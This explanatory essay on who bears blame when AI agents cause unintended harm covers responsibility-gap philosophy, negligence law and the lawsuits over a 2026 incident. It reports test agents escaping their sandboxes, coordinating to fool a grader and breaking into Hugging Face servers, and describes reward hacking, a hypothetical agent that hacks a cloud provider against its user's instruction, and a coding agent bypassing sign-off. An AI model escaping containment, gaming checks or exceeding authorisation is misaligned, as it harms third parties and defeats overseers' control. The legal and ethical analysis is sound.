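# Who is to blame when an AI agent does harm that no human intended

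## Why is it hard to blame anyone for what an AI agent does on its own?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps with little human direction. Given a task, it may search files, write and run programs, send messages or use other people's websites, choosing each step based on the result of the last. Some steps can harm people who have nothing to do with the task, and a few would be crimes if a person took them. Nobody can sue or prosecute the agent, because courts and legislatures treat it as a thing. The people involved may not have chosen the harmful step or known about it. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the early 2000s over who should answer for such harm, mostly using imaginary examples.

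There has been a real case since July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known weakness and tells it to use that weakness to fetch a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof of success. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers to keep them off the internet and out of contact with one another, but they got around both barriers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran their own commands on dozens of its servers, and took login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Agents also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network.

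The best count of the participants comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used a makeshift message board that one agent had started, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

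The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag without solving the task. But some had read the published paper on the test and concluded that a grader would go through their records and fail any agent that had got its flag improperly, so they looked for information about the grader in order to fool it. METR sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found that 97 showed an interest in the grader and 89 an interest in solutions or in records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough, since METR had an AI model do the sorting and did not check it closely. The first public statement, of July 21, described the models as seeking test solutions (OpenAI, 2026), but METR's figures suggest that interest in the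 grader was at least as common. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had found its flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by handing in what they had.

OpenAI's August account describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", and METR's findings support this. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified weakness. Many agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task; one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another hesitated to do unauthorised harm to a real company, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO". (Words like "noted" and "refused" describe the text the models produced. Whether a court could ever find a state of mind behind that text is a separate question.) Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue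 AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt, which is still missing from the public record.

OpenAI had set the agents to attack one target by one route, but they attacked a different company. The computer scientist Cal Newport is therefore wrong to argue, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, that the agents did not go astray since hacking into servers is just what such systems are for. But he also argues that the real trouble was OpenAI's sloppiness, and OpenAI's own account supports him on this. The company ran the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products. It already had software that monitors agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on this test. It later found that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up can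 cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. Most of the difficulty in assigning blame arises because nobody chose the break-in, but people did choose the conditions that made it possible.

### Tools, bugs and choices

AI agents can be involved in harm in different ways. If a fraudster tells an agent to trick pensioners out of their savings, the fraudster intends the harm and the agent is an instrument, so the old rules on fraud need little change. A billing program might also charge every customer twice because a programmer made a coding error. Nobody intended that, and the program did not select it from among alternatives, but courts have long experience with defective products and careless work.

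The Hugging Face break-in differed from both of these because the agents had a harmless goal, passing a test, but chose a harmful way to reach it. That kind of harm makes the usual ways of assigning blame harder to apply.

It can be hard to tell such behavior from an ordinary bug. AI developers call it "reward hacking" when a model scores well on a task in a way its trainers never intended. OpenAI found that complicated cheating, such as searching for hidden files and grading code, became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training then reinforced it. An engineer could fairly call that a defect. But it differs from the faulty line in the billing program, which does the same wrong thing every time and which someone can find and correct. When agents built on the same models faced the same message board, most joined in but some left.

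### The legal ideas

Harm can lead to a civil case, in which the victim sues, usually for money, or a criminal case, in which the state prosecutes to punish the offender. One act, such as a punch, can lead to both. Most civil claims between strangers are in tort, the branch of law that deals with civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

Most crimes require both an act and a guilty mind (in Latin, *mens rea*), which may be intention, knowledge, or recklessness, meaning consciously running an unjustified risk. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the crime of hacking lies in *knowingly* breaking into a site. In July the agents performed the acts, but a court could not find them guilty because they are not persons. There is no evidence that any of OpenAI's staff meant to attack Hugging Face. In the opinion article *Make AI Companies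 Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Darryl Slabe (2026), a researcher on AI liability, describes the result as conduct that was criminal in substance but out of the law's reach. He adds that this was not an isolated case. Anthropic, a rival developer, reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta made a similar disclosure.

Tort law is less demanding. The most common claim is negligence, where the victim must show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm. Negligence is a milder form of fault than intention. Under strict liability, the victim need not prove fault. The defendant pays if its activity or product caused the harm, even if the defendant was careful. Under vicarious liability, one person pays for a wrong that another committed, as an employer does for an employee. The difference matters a great deal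 for AI agents because vicarious liability, unlike strict liability, requires another wrongdoer, and a thing such as an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong.

To establish causation, lawyers ask first whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and then whether the connection is close enough to justify liability. The second question often depends on whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen such harm. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), the legal scholar John Danaher discusses the lawyer Ryan Calo's worry that machines that learn do things their makers could not reasonably foresee, so a victim may find nobody whom negligence law obliges to pay.

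Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm depends on how specifically it is described. Hardly anyone could have predicted that 700 agents would ransack Hugging Face for clues about a grader that did not exist, but it was much easier to predict that a model with strong hacking skills, and with its usual refusals reduced for the test, might get out and hack somebody. Courts in negligence cases generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, so unpredictability is a smaller obstacle to blame than it first appears.

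The law treats an AI agent as a thing, so only a person or a company can be liable for the harm it does. Heather Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that when an object does damage, lawyers normally trace it back to someone who can hold duties, and if they find no one, they call it an "act of god". With an AI agent, there are usually several parties who might be liable. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to work in its organisation, and the user gives it tasks. For example, a travel company might rent a model from a developer and turn it into a booking agent, which a customer then asks for a cheap flight. If the agent gets the fare by breaking into an airline's system, the developer, the travel company and the customer can each blame the other two.

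With older machines, the instruction manual settled most such disputes. *The responsibility gap* (Andreas Matthias, 2004) uses the example of a candle. If I burn down my house while using a candle properly, I am responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. The shared understanding of what a candle does marks where the maker's control stops and the user's begins. No manual lists what an AI agent will do when a task turns out to be impossible. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Mark Burgess would put the final responsibility on the agent's owner, arguing that whoever receives a model's output is free to reject it. This rule is simple but harsh on a small deployer that can neither inspect the model nor retrain it. The problem does not arise in the July case, because OpenAI built the models, ran them and set them the tasks. Blame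 was hard to place even there, which suggests that the number of parties in the chain is only part of the difficulty.

### What blame is for

People who ask who is to blame may want to condemn a wrong, get the victim compensated, or make the next harm less likely. When a drunk driver hits a pedestrian, the driver is the right target for all three purposes. With AI agents, the right target depends on the purpose, so a legal rule can serve one purpose well and another badly.

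If the government compensated every victim of an AI agent out of general taxation, developers would have no more reason to be careful than before. Strict liability would also compensate victims, and it would give developers a financial reason to prevent harm, at least if they can afford the damages. But an order to pay under strict liability is not a criticism of the firm, because a firm that took every precaution pays the same as one that took none. A criminal fine is a criticism, but the money goes to the state rather than the victim.

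Hugging Face did not sue. It worked with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe thinks was the rational course for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. That arrangement may have helped with Hugging Face's losses, but it did not settle whether anyone had done wrong. Slabe argues that damages move money between two parties, while a conviction condemns in public and can come with orders to reform. Readers can accept this distinction even if they doubt that OpenAI deserves condemnation. Much of the dispute over whether AI agents leave a gap in the law arises because some people have compensation in mind and others have condemnation in mind.

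### The responsibility gap

The claim that such a hole exists goes back to Matthias. Set out in steps, his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. We may justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among different actions.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot predict or control everything it does.
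3. So for some of what the machine does, we cannot justly hold its makers or operators responsible.
4. The machine cannot bear responsibility either.
5. So for some of the harm that such machines do, there is nobody whom we can justly hold responsible.

Most of the paper defends the claim about lost control. In an ordinary program, the programmer writes every line and can check it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules. A system that keeps learning by trial and error while in use will inevitably make errors. And a human supervisor cannot keep up with a machine that works faster or knows more. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted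 or prevented this. Matthias thinks we cannot realistically give such machines up, so he concludes that morality and law will have to find some way of dealing with the gap.

The argument doesn't fully fit today's agents. A language model does most of its learning before anyone puts it to work, so it seldom does harm by experimenting on the job, as the lift does. Its maker can also see more of what it does than Matthias supposed. OpenAI could read its agents' written reasoning afterwards, and the monitoring it had neglected to turn on would have caught the early signs. A company's control over an agent is a matter of degree, and the company can spend more to increase it.

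In a footnote, Matthias allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* lifts of this type without a proper warning of the dangers. He sets this aside as a different point, but for a lawyer it is close to the main one, because negligence claims against manufacturers are very often about earlier decisions, such as what to release, how to test it, whom to warn and whether to keep watch. A manufacturer can fully control those decisions even if it couldn't control what the lift did during the half-hour on the 34th floor.

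The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow reached a similar gap by a different argument in "Killer Robots" (2007), an article on weapons that select their own targets. He considers holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine responsible, and rejects all three. The programmer did not choose the target, the officer's orders did not determine it, and the machine cannot properly be punished, since punishment would mean nothing to it. He thus defends the premise that the machine cannot bear responsibility, which Matthias more or less takes for granted. Sparrow then adds the premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons, whereas Matthias asks society to adapt to the machines. Few people would apply Sparrow's added premise, which comes from the ethics of war, to a booking agent.

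Matthias explicitly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which is the weakest part of his argument as a guide to law. His first premise may be true of moral blame, but it is false of compensation, because courts make people pay for harm they did not control whenever they apply strict or vicarious liability. Few people think every such judgment is unjust. Danaher accepts this, and writes that if the worry is that victims will go unpaid, lawmakers can address it with some mix of strict liability, vicarious liability and social insurance.

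### The retribution gap

Danaher's own concern is punishment. He gives his argument in six steps, here in paraphrase:

1. When an agent causes moral harm, people look for someone to blame and punish, either the agent or whoever they think answers for it, and many philosophers hold that they are right to.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more such harm.
3. So people will want to blame and punish the robots, or their makers and programmers.
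4. But neither the robots nor their makers and programmers will be fitting targets.
5. If people want a target for punishment and no fitting one exists, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will open a retribution gap.

Danaher bases the first step on psychology. People readily see intention behind events, they will accept a loss themselves to punish someone who breaks a group's rules, and in experiments they match punishment to how blameworthy the offender seems, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. The argument depends mostly on the fourth step. Danaher adopts the view that deserved punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. He doubts that robots have the right sort of mental states. Their makers do, but they will often neither intend the harm nor consciously risk it, and whatever blame remains is spread thinly over a large team. He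 concludes that blaming a maker gets harder as machines become more autonomous, though he allows that it can sometimes be right.

The July break-in shows both the strength and the weakness of that fourth step. A prosecutor looking for fault at OpenAI could point to reduced safeguards, monitoring left off, and early warnings that one team saw but senior people did not connect. Perhaps some of that amounts to serious carelessness, but we would blame a person much more for spending three days breaking into a company's servers while remarking that it was unethical. Danaher calls this attenuation, meaning that there may be some blame to assign, but less than the deed seems to call for.

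A believer in deserved punishment could answer that if nobody deserves punishment, nobody is escaping it, so there is no gap to regret. Danaher accepts this logic but fears that people who want to punish someone when nobody deserves it may find a scapegoat. He also sees a danger in the opposite direction. People readily blame machines that seem human, so a company might design its robots to attract blame that the company deserves. Headlines about AI that has "gone rogue" can have the same effect without anyone intending it, which is a good reason to take Newport's complaint seriously even where he overstates it.

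### Replies to the gap arguments

Johannes Himmelreich, in "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), denies that the humans in charge lack control. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon may not pick its targets, but she controls whether it inflicts any harm, and that control can be enough to make her responsible. The same reasoning applies to a developer that can decline to run a test or stop it halfway. This is a strong reply about control, but it addresses knowledge less fully, which Matthias also requires. The power to prevent something does not make a person blameworthy if she had no reason to expect it.

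Daniel Tigard goes further in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021). He disputes both the first premise, that responsibility has a single strict test, and the premise that the machine can bear none. He argues that holding someone responsible is a flexible set of practices, such as judging character, demanding reasons and imposing consequences, and that some of these can apply to machines. This may well be true of moral life, but it is less useful to a court, which has to name a defendant that can pay or serve a sentence.

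In "Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: what is the problem?" (2022), Peter Königs argues that those who believe in responsibility gaps have not made clear when one would occur or shown why it would be bad. His first challenge casts doubt on the step from lost control to missing responsibility. His second questions the usually unstated premise that every serious harm ought to have someone to blame for it. A handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, likewise claims that autonomous systems need not produce a gap and that a gap need not be a problem. People already accept that some accidents are nobody's fault. Matthias himself gives the example of a remotely driven Mars vehicle lost in a sandstorm, where society absorbs the cost. But an occasional accident is easier to accept than a whole class of harm from which particular companies profit, which is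 what AI agents could bring.

In "Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?" (2022), Maximilian Kiener grants for the sake of argument that the gap exists, but he denies Matthias's further claim that our existing concepts cannot close it. He argues that people can *take* responsibility, much as they can give consent, by declaring themselves answerable for what an AI system does, either before or after the harm. He means answerable in a limited sense, and he rejects an earlier proposal that military commanders should accept punishment in advance for whatever their weapons do. Danaher discusses a similar idea for business, in which a robot company's senior managers would bear command responsibility for its products, and thinks that it might work, with some pitfalls. Kiener's version leaves the retribution gap open, because a person who has made herself answerable owes an account of the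 harm but does not deserve punishment merely by taking responsibility.

OpenAI's August report looks much like this kind of answerability. The company wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", explained what had gone wrong and described what it would change. But it published by choice, set the limits of METR's inquiry and kept the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. Slabe objects that a voluntary blog post, a commercial partnership and a self-audit took the place of accountability. If answering for harm is voluntary, a company can decline to do it, which is a reason to want liability that applies whether or not the company volunteers. Matthias has himself shifted his focus towards companies, telling The Irish Times (2023), nearly two decades after his paper, that closing the gap means tackling firms like Google and Apple.

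## What can a victim claim today by proving carelessness?

Someone harmed by a stranger's AI agent usually has no contract with anyone involved, so the obvious claim is in negligence. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar who gives a qualified defence of applying negligence to the makers of large AI models, calls it the common law's "most general and flexible cause of action". To recover anything, the victim must prove a duty of care, a breach of it and a loss that the breach caused. She must also show that the loss was not too remote, which mostly means that a reasonable person would have foreseen that type of loss. In American courts, she must show that her claim is more than 50% likely to be true, according to the legal magazine Lawfare.

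In May 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper that applies these steps to an invented case. It draws on a working group of more than 20 members, mostly lawyers, including some from OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Alice uses a personal AI assistant that can operate a web browser. Company Y sells the assistant, which it built from a second firm's model and a third firm's software for clicking and typing. Y's terms forbid illegal use, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly, and make the user responsible for whatever the agent does. Alice keeps her phone number and card details in a document hosted by Z, a cloud provider, and gives the agent access to it. Whenever she sets a task, she tells the agent to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step.

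One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at midnight, so the agent cannot open the document, and it hacks into Z's servers to get the details. Its written reasoning describes the hack as a high-impact step that would normally need Alice's permission, but notes that she is asleep and the class may soon be full. The break-in prolongs Z's downtime and costs it money. It also exposes other customers' documents, and identity thieves use the data to steal from some of them. Z and these customers want compensation. (The paper came out two months before OpenAI's agents did something similar to Hugging Face.)

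### Did anyone owe Z a duty?

The working group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the firms could foreseeably harm someone like Z. But Singapore's courts also require "proximity", a sufficiently close and direct relationship between the two sides. Y had no dealings with Z's other customers, and a duty to protect them looks much like a duty to protect everyone who keeps anything online, which courts are reluctant to impose.

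The best reply is that these firms mean their products to be used by huge numbers of people. Some members of the group added that a firm with control over how an agent works ought to have its potential victims in mind. A car maker, for example, owes a duty to pedestrians it will never meet. Z's case is weaker than an injured pedestrian's, though, because courts have long been warier of claims for financial loss than for physical injury. In many American states, courts could dismiss Z's claim at the outset for that reason.

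On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on how the private law of England and Wales treats harm that AI causes without anyone intending it. The statement does not bind the courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted its earlier statements. The Taskforce concludes that contract and negligence law can handle most such harm and that England needs no new liability regime for AI.

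Liability for carelessness varies along the supply chain. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and developers of narrow, task-specific applications may often owe a duty of care. It says developers of general-purpose models are in most circumstances unlikely to be liable when others use the models in unforeseeable or poorly tested ways. The law firm A&O Shearman explains in *AI liability* that such a model has so many possible uses that it may be hard to show its developer should have foreseen a particular one. The firm thinks this leaves companies like Y in a "squeezed middle", exposed to claims that they may be unable to pass on to the model's developer.

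In Alice's case this would protect the model developer less than it seems to. Booking a class is a very foreseeable use of an assistant. The agent's method was surprising, but that method depends heavily on the model's training, which the developer, not Y, controls.

### Who was careless?

If a court does find a duty, Z has to show what each defendant should have done differently.

**The model developer** could have trained the model to follow instructions such as Alice's and to refuse to break into computers. It could also have warned Y about known weaknesses, such as how often the model actually stops to ask for confirmation. Z has a good claim if the developer found such a weakness in its own tests and neither fixed nor disclosed it. If the developer trained, tested and warned as well as the state of the art allows, Z probably loses, because negligence law requires only reasonable care.

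**Company Y** is the more promising target. It chose to sell the public an agent that could do almost anything in a browser, and it could have tested whether the agent took illegal shortcuts. It could also have written software that blocks certain actions until Alice approves them, whereas her own safeguard was a line of text that the model could override. But an approval step might not have worked either. One member told the group about a real coding agent that needed sign-off from a head of engineering who was off work in another time zone. The agent got round the requirement and put its change into the live product. Y's terms give it little defence against Z's claim, since a contract ordinarily binds only the people who made it.

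**The firm that supplied the clicking and typing software** has a strong defence because its tool worked properly and did what the agent told it to. Z could argue that the tool should have refused, but that would be convincing only in special circumstances, such as an attack launched through a website already known to be harmful.

**Alice** is the easiest to excuse. The working group suggested judging her by what a reasonable non-technical user would do, and she had capped the spending on her card and told the agent to ask first. She could have stayed up to watch it, but then she would have gained little by using an agent.

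**Z** may also face claims from its customers that its security was poor. If Z was careless, that would also reduce the damages it could recover, under a rule called contributory negligence. IMDA's example assumes that Z met the industry standard. It is unsettled whether that standard should include defences aimed specifically at AI agents, and the answer may change as more people use agents.

Nobody can yet say with much confidence how much testing or monitoring is "reasonable" for an AI agent. A claimant may get some help from the defendant's own documents. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, points out that lawyers may cite a company's AI policies and public promises as evidence of the care it should have taken.

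### Proving the cause

The first question about causation is whether the harm would have happened even without the carelessness, which lawyers call the "but for" test. In its written reasoning, the agent mentioned Alice's instruction and then gave a reason for going ahead anyway, so a better-worded instruction would probably have made no difference. That helps Alice, but IMDA warns that such reasoning is not always a faithful account of what led to the action.

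The working group disagreed about how hard it is to prove carelessness. Some members thought it close to impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what went wrong in a system whose behaviour comes from its training data, especially when the developer holds the evidence. Others thought the courts could cope, as they have with other complicated technology. The first group is surely right that proof is expensive. But a claimant can sometimes make her case without finding the flaw inside the model, by naming a precaution that the defendant should have taken and showing that it would probably have prevented the harm.

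Experiments can sometimes settle whether a safeguard would have prevented the harm. An expert can run an agent many times with and without the safeguard, and A&O Shearman reports that the Taskforce expects such simulations to help prove causation. OpenAI's findings about what its usual safeguards and monitoring would have done in July are similar evidence. If a defendant has failed to keep the records needed for such a test, English courts can draw inferences in the claimant's favour.

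Courts can also relax the "but for" test when several firms' carelessness together causes a single harm, though no one firm's carelessness was necessary or sufficient for it. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that proving a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage may then be enough, and that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. This would help Z if the developer's training and Y's design were both at fault.

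AI agents also raise a less familiar problem of causation. A knife maker is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce uses this comparison to explain why developers will seldom be liable when criminals misuse their AI. A developer might argue that an agent's own choice also breaks the chain. APIL, an association of British personal injury lawyers, warned that this would leave injured people with a "justice gap".

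A victim must prove duty and carelessness, because the Taskforce accepts that English law generally imposes no liability here without fault, apart from some defective physical products. The Taskforce does think it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Freshfields places that remark in the discussion of causation, which concerns only whether the agent's act breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the harm.

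### How exact must the foresight be?

A defendant's best remaining argument is often that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Since only the *type* of harm has to be foreseeable, the argument's success depends largely on how broadly a court describes that type.

The classic authority is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case that went to the House of Lords. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left a manhole open and unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. No one would have predicted the explosion. But it was easy to predict that a child might get burned playing with a lamp, and the Lords held that this was enough for liability. IMDA cites a Singapore decision that follows the same rule.

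It suggests a modern equivalent. A company has an agent trade on a market, and the agent takes money from other users' accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it could have foreseen that a trading agent might lose people money, if only by trading badly. On this view, the theft is an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm.

That may be too quick, because "financial loss" is so broad that almost any business could foresee it, and a bad trade hurts the company's own clients while theft hurts strangers. Courts sometimes describe the harm more narrowly. Soon after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, the English Court of Appeal refused compensation to a worker burned when a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals and the liquid erupted. A splash was foreseeable, but the court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident. IMDA admits that the line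 between type and method can be fine. In Alice's case, Z would say that it suffered a foreseeable loss of data and business, and Y would say that no one expects an assistant that books restaurants to start hacking.

Some of the working group offered Z a bolder argument. They said everyone now knows that AI agents do unexpected things, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen the unexpected and accepted the risk. They added that how much freedom an agent has is a design choice. IMDA rightly doubts that this is enough, because "something unexpected" is not a defined type of harm. If the argument worked, every loss an agent caused would count as foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement would no longer limit anything. In *Hughes* the workers could have foreseen burns, which are a much more specific harm than an accident of some sort.

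But a claimant can strengthen the argument by being more specific. She can say that an agent whose task is blocked may get round the block without permission, and that this may include breaking into a computer system and exposing what is on it. That describes a type of harm, and the evidence for it is growing. The group already had the example of the coding agent that got round its approval step, and since then there have been the attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions that Anthropic found in its own tests. The test is what was foreseeable when the defendant was careless, so a firm that released Alice's assistant in 2024 would have a much better excuse than one that released it today.

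### The defence that California has abolished

In California, a company can no longer defend itself by arguing that its AI agent did the harm and the company did not. Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which began as AB 316, has applied since January 2026 to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

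When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed the bill in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), it knew of no defendant who had won with this argument, but it cited one that had tried, Air Canada. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

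Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even where the evidence bore on causation, foreseeability or other people's fault. The final text addresses that fear by allowing a defendant to raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to argue that another person or company was at fault.

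If Z sued in California, Y could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted on its own. It could still argue that a reasonable company would not have foreseen the hack, and that the model developer was more to blame. Much of the evidence for the barred defence would also support the argument about foreseeability, since the agent's independence would make its behaviour hard to foresee. The Committee stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, and one of the bill's supporters conceded that the bill does not make this easier.

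The statute removes an argument that was already failing and does not affect the stronger ones. It may matter more in future, as agents come to seem more human and juries become more willing to blame them. In one state, at least, it addresses Danaher's worry that machines will attract the blame their makers deserve.

### California v. OpenAI

Hugging Face has not sued over the July attack, but it would have a much easier negligence case than Alice, because OpenAI filled every role in the supply chain and ran the test without its usual safeguards.

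California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but not for negligence. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit, in San Francisco Superior Court, names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. It relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares. These claims fit a state that wants to change a company's behaviour, whereas negligence mainly lets a victim recover a loss. States can also plead negligence, as Florida did in its June suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

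Foreseeability is still central to California's case. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable" environment without proper oversight, deliberately removed protections that it gives its public models, and ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. The complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua.

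If these allegations are true, they fit the rule in *Hughes* well, since it would be enough that OpenAI could have foreseen escaped agents breaking into somebody's systems. Of the 80 incidents, though, only those that happened before July bear on whether the attack was foreseeable.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the alleged nuisance. He also wants restitution, any profits from the practices, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. A thousand violations would cost a defendant only $2.5 million, so the orders and the claim to profits are probably the greater threat.

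OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that he also said the company has published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and will keep working with the attorney general. This reply is awkward as a legal defence because the more widely the labs recognised the problem, the harder it is to call the attack unforeseeable, unless OpenAI can show that they recognised it only afterwards. As of early December 2026 there was no known ruling in the case, and California's allegations remained unproved.

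### When everyone was careful

Suppose the model developer trained and tested its model as well as anyone knows how. Suppose also that Y built in sensible approval steps and explained the remaining risks, Z kept its security up to standard, and Alice gave her usual instructions, but the agent hacks Z anyway. IMDA's working group took this possibility seriously because the safeguards on general-purpose agents still have limits.

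Greater foresight by the defendants would not save Z's claim here, because they may all have known that a break-in was possible and still have taken reasonable care. A good driver likewise knows that accidents happen and can still have one without being at fault. The California statute would not help Z either, because Y could defend itself by showing that it had been careful, without blaming the agent.

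Z could argue that selling such an agent was itself careless. The working group accepted that deployers can be careless in choosing what to use an agent for, and the argument would have some force if the agent were running a hospital's drug supply. A court seems less likely to accept it for an assistant that books classes and very rarely does harm. A few victims have better protection, though Z's customers could not count on anything similar. A&O Shearman gives the example of a hospital, which could be liable to a patient for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even after taking all reasonable steps, because it cannot delegate its duty to patients.

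The Taskforce acknowledges that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops further. IMDA's group could not agree on whether strict liability would be better. In England, when nobody is at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" for now, as Freshfields quotes the Taskforce. In Alice's case, it would fall on Z and on the customers whose data leaked, who had no say in whether Alice used an agent and gained nothing from it.

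## How has the law treated animals that do harm?

English law makes people who keep animals pay for some harm that is nobody's fault, but it does not do the same to people who run software. If a neighbour's horse had panicked, broken through a sound fence and wrecked Z's servers, Z might well have recovered its losses even though the neighbour had taken every reasonable care. Several scholars have looked to the law on animals for a rule about AI agents, because animals are property, cannot be sued and act without waiting for orders. Lawmakers have at various times punished the animal, made its owner pay or hand it over, confiscated whatever had killed someone, and held the keeper liable without fault.

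### Oxen and pigs on trial

The Book of Exodus (21:28-32) has a rule for an ox that gores a person to death. The community must stone the ox, whether or not its owner is at fault, and nobody may eat its meat. The owner goes free unless the ox had a habit of goring and he ignored a warning to keep it in. In that case he must die too, though he may be able to pay a ransom instead. If the victim is a slave, the ox's owner pays the slave's master thirty shekels of silver. The older Babylonian laws of Hammurabi also held the owner liable only if he had been warned, but he owed only money, and the laws did not punish the ox.

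In medieval and early modern Europe, especially France, courts put animals on trial. In 1457 a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court spared them because there was no proof that they had taken part. Church courts ordered pests such as rats and weevils to leave and threatened them with a curse.

Historians treat these stories with caution. Many come from a 1906 book by the American scholar E. P. Evans, who drew on sources of uneven quality. The surviving record of the hanging of a sow at Falaise, in Normandy, in 1386 is a receipt for the hangman's pay. Writers still say that the authorities dressed her in human clothes, but that detail comes from much later accounts. Scholars also disagree about the purpose of the trials. The economist Peter Leeson thinks that church courts tried pests to strengthen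 people's belief in the Church's curses, so that they would pay their tithes. *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, by the legal scholar Edward Kirton-Darling, discusses another view, that a trial helped a community recover from a shocking death by naming a culprit and casting it out. Either explanation could be true even if nobody believed that the animals had guilty minds.

Hanging a pig at least prevented that pig from doing more harm. Punishing an AI agent might not achieve even this, as Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. If a court shut down a single running copy, the user could open a new chat and carry on. If it punished the whole model, the penalty would also fall on copies that had done nothing, whereas the court at Savigny spared the piglets for lack of proof against them. Withdrawing a model would prevent harm, but the company that owns it would bear the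 loss, so this really penalises the owner.

### Pay or hand it over
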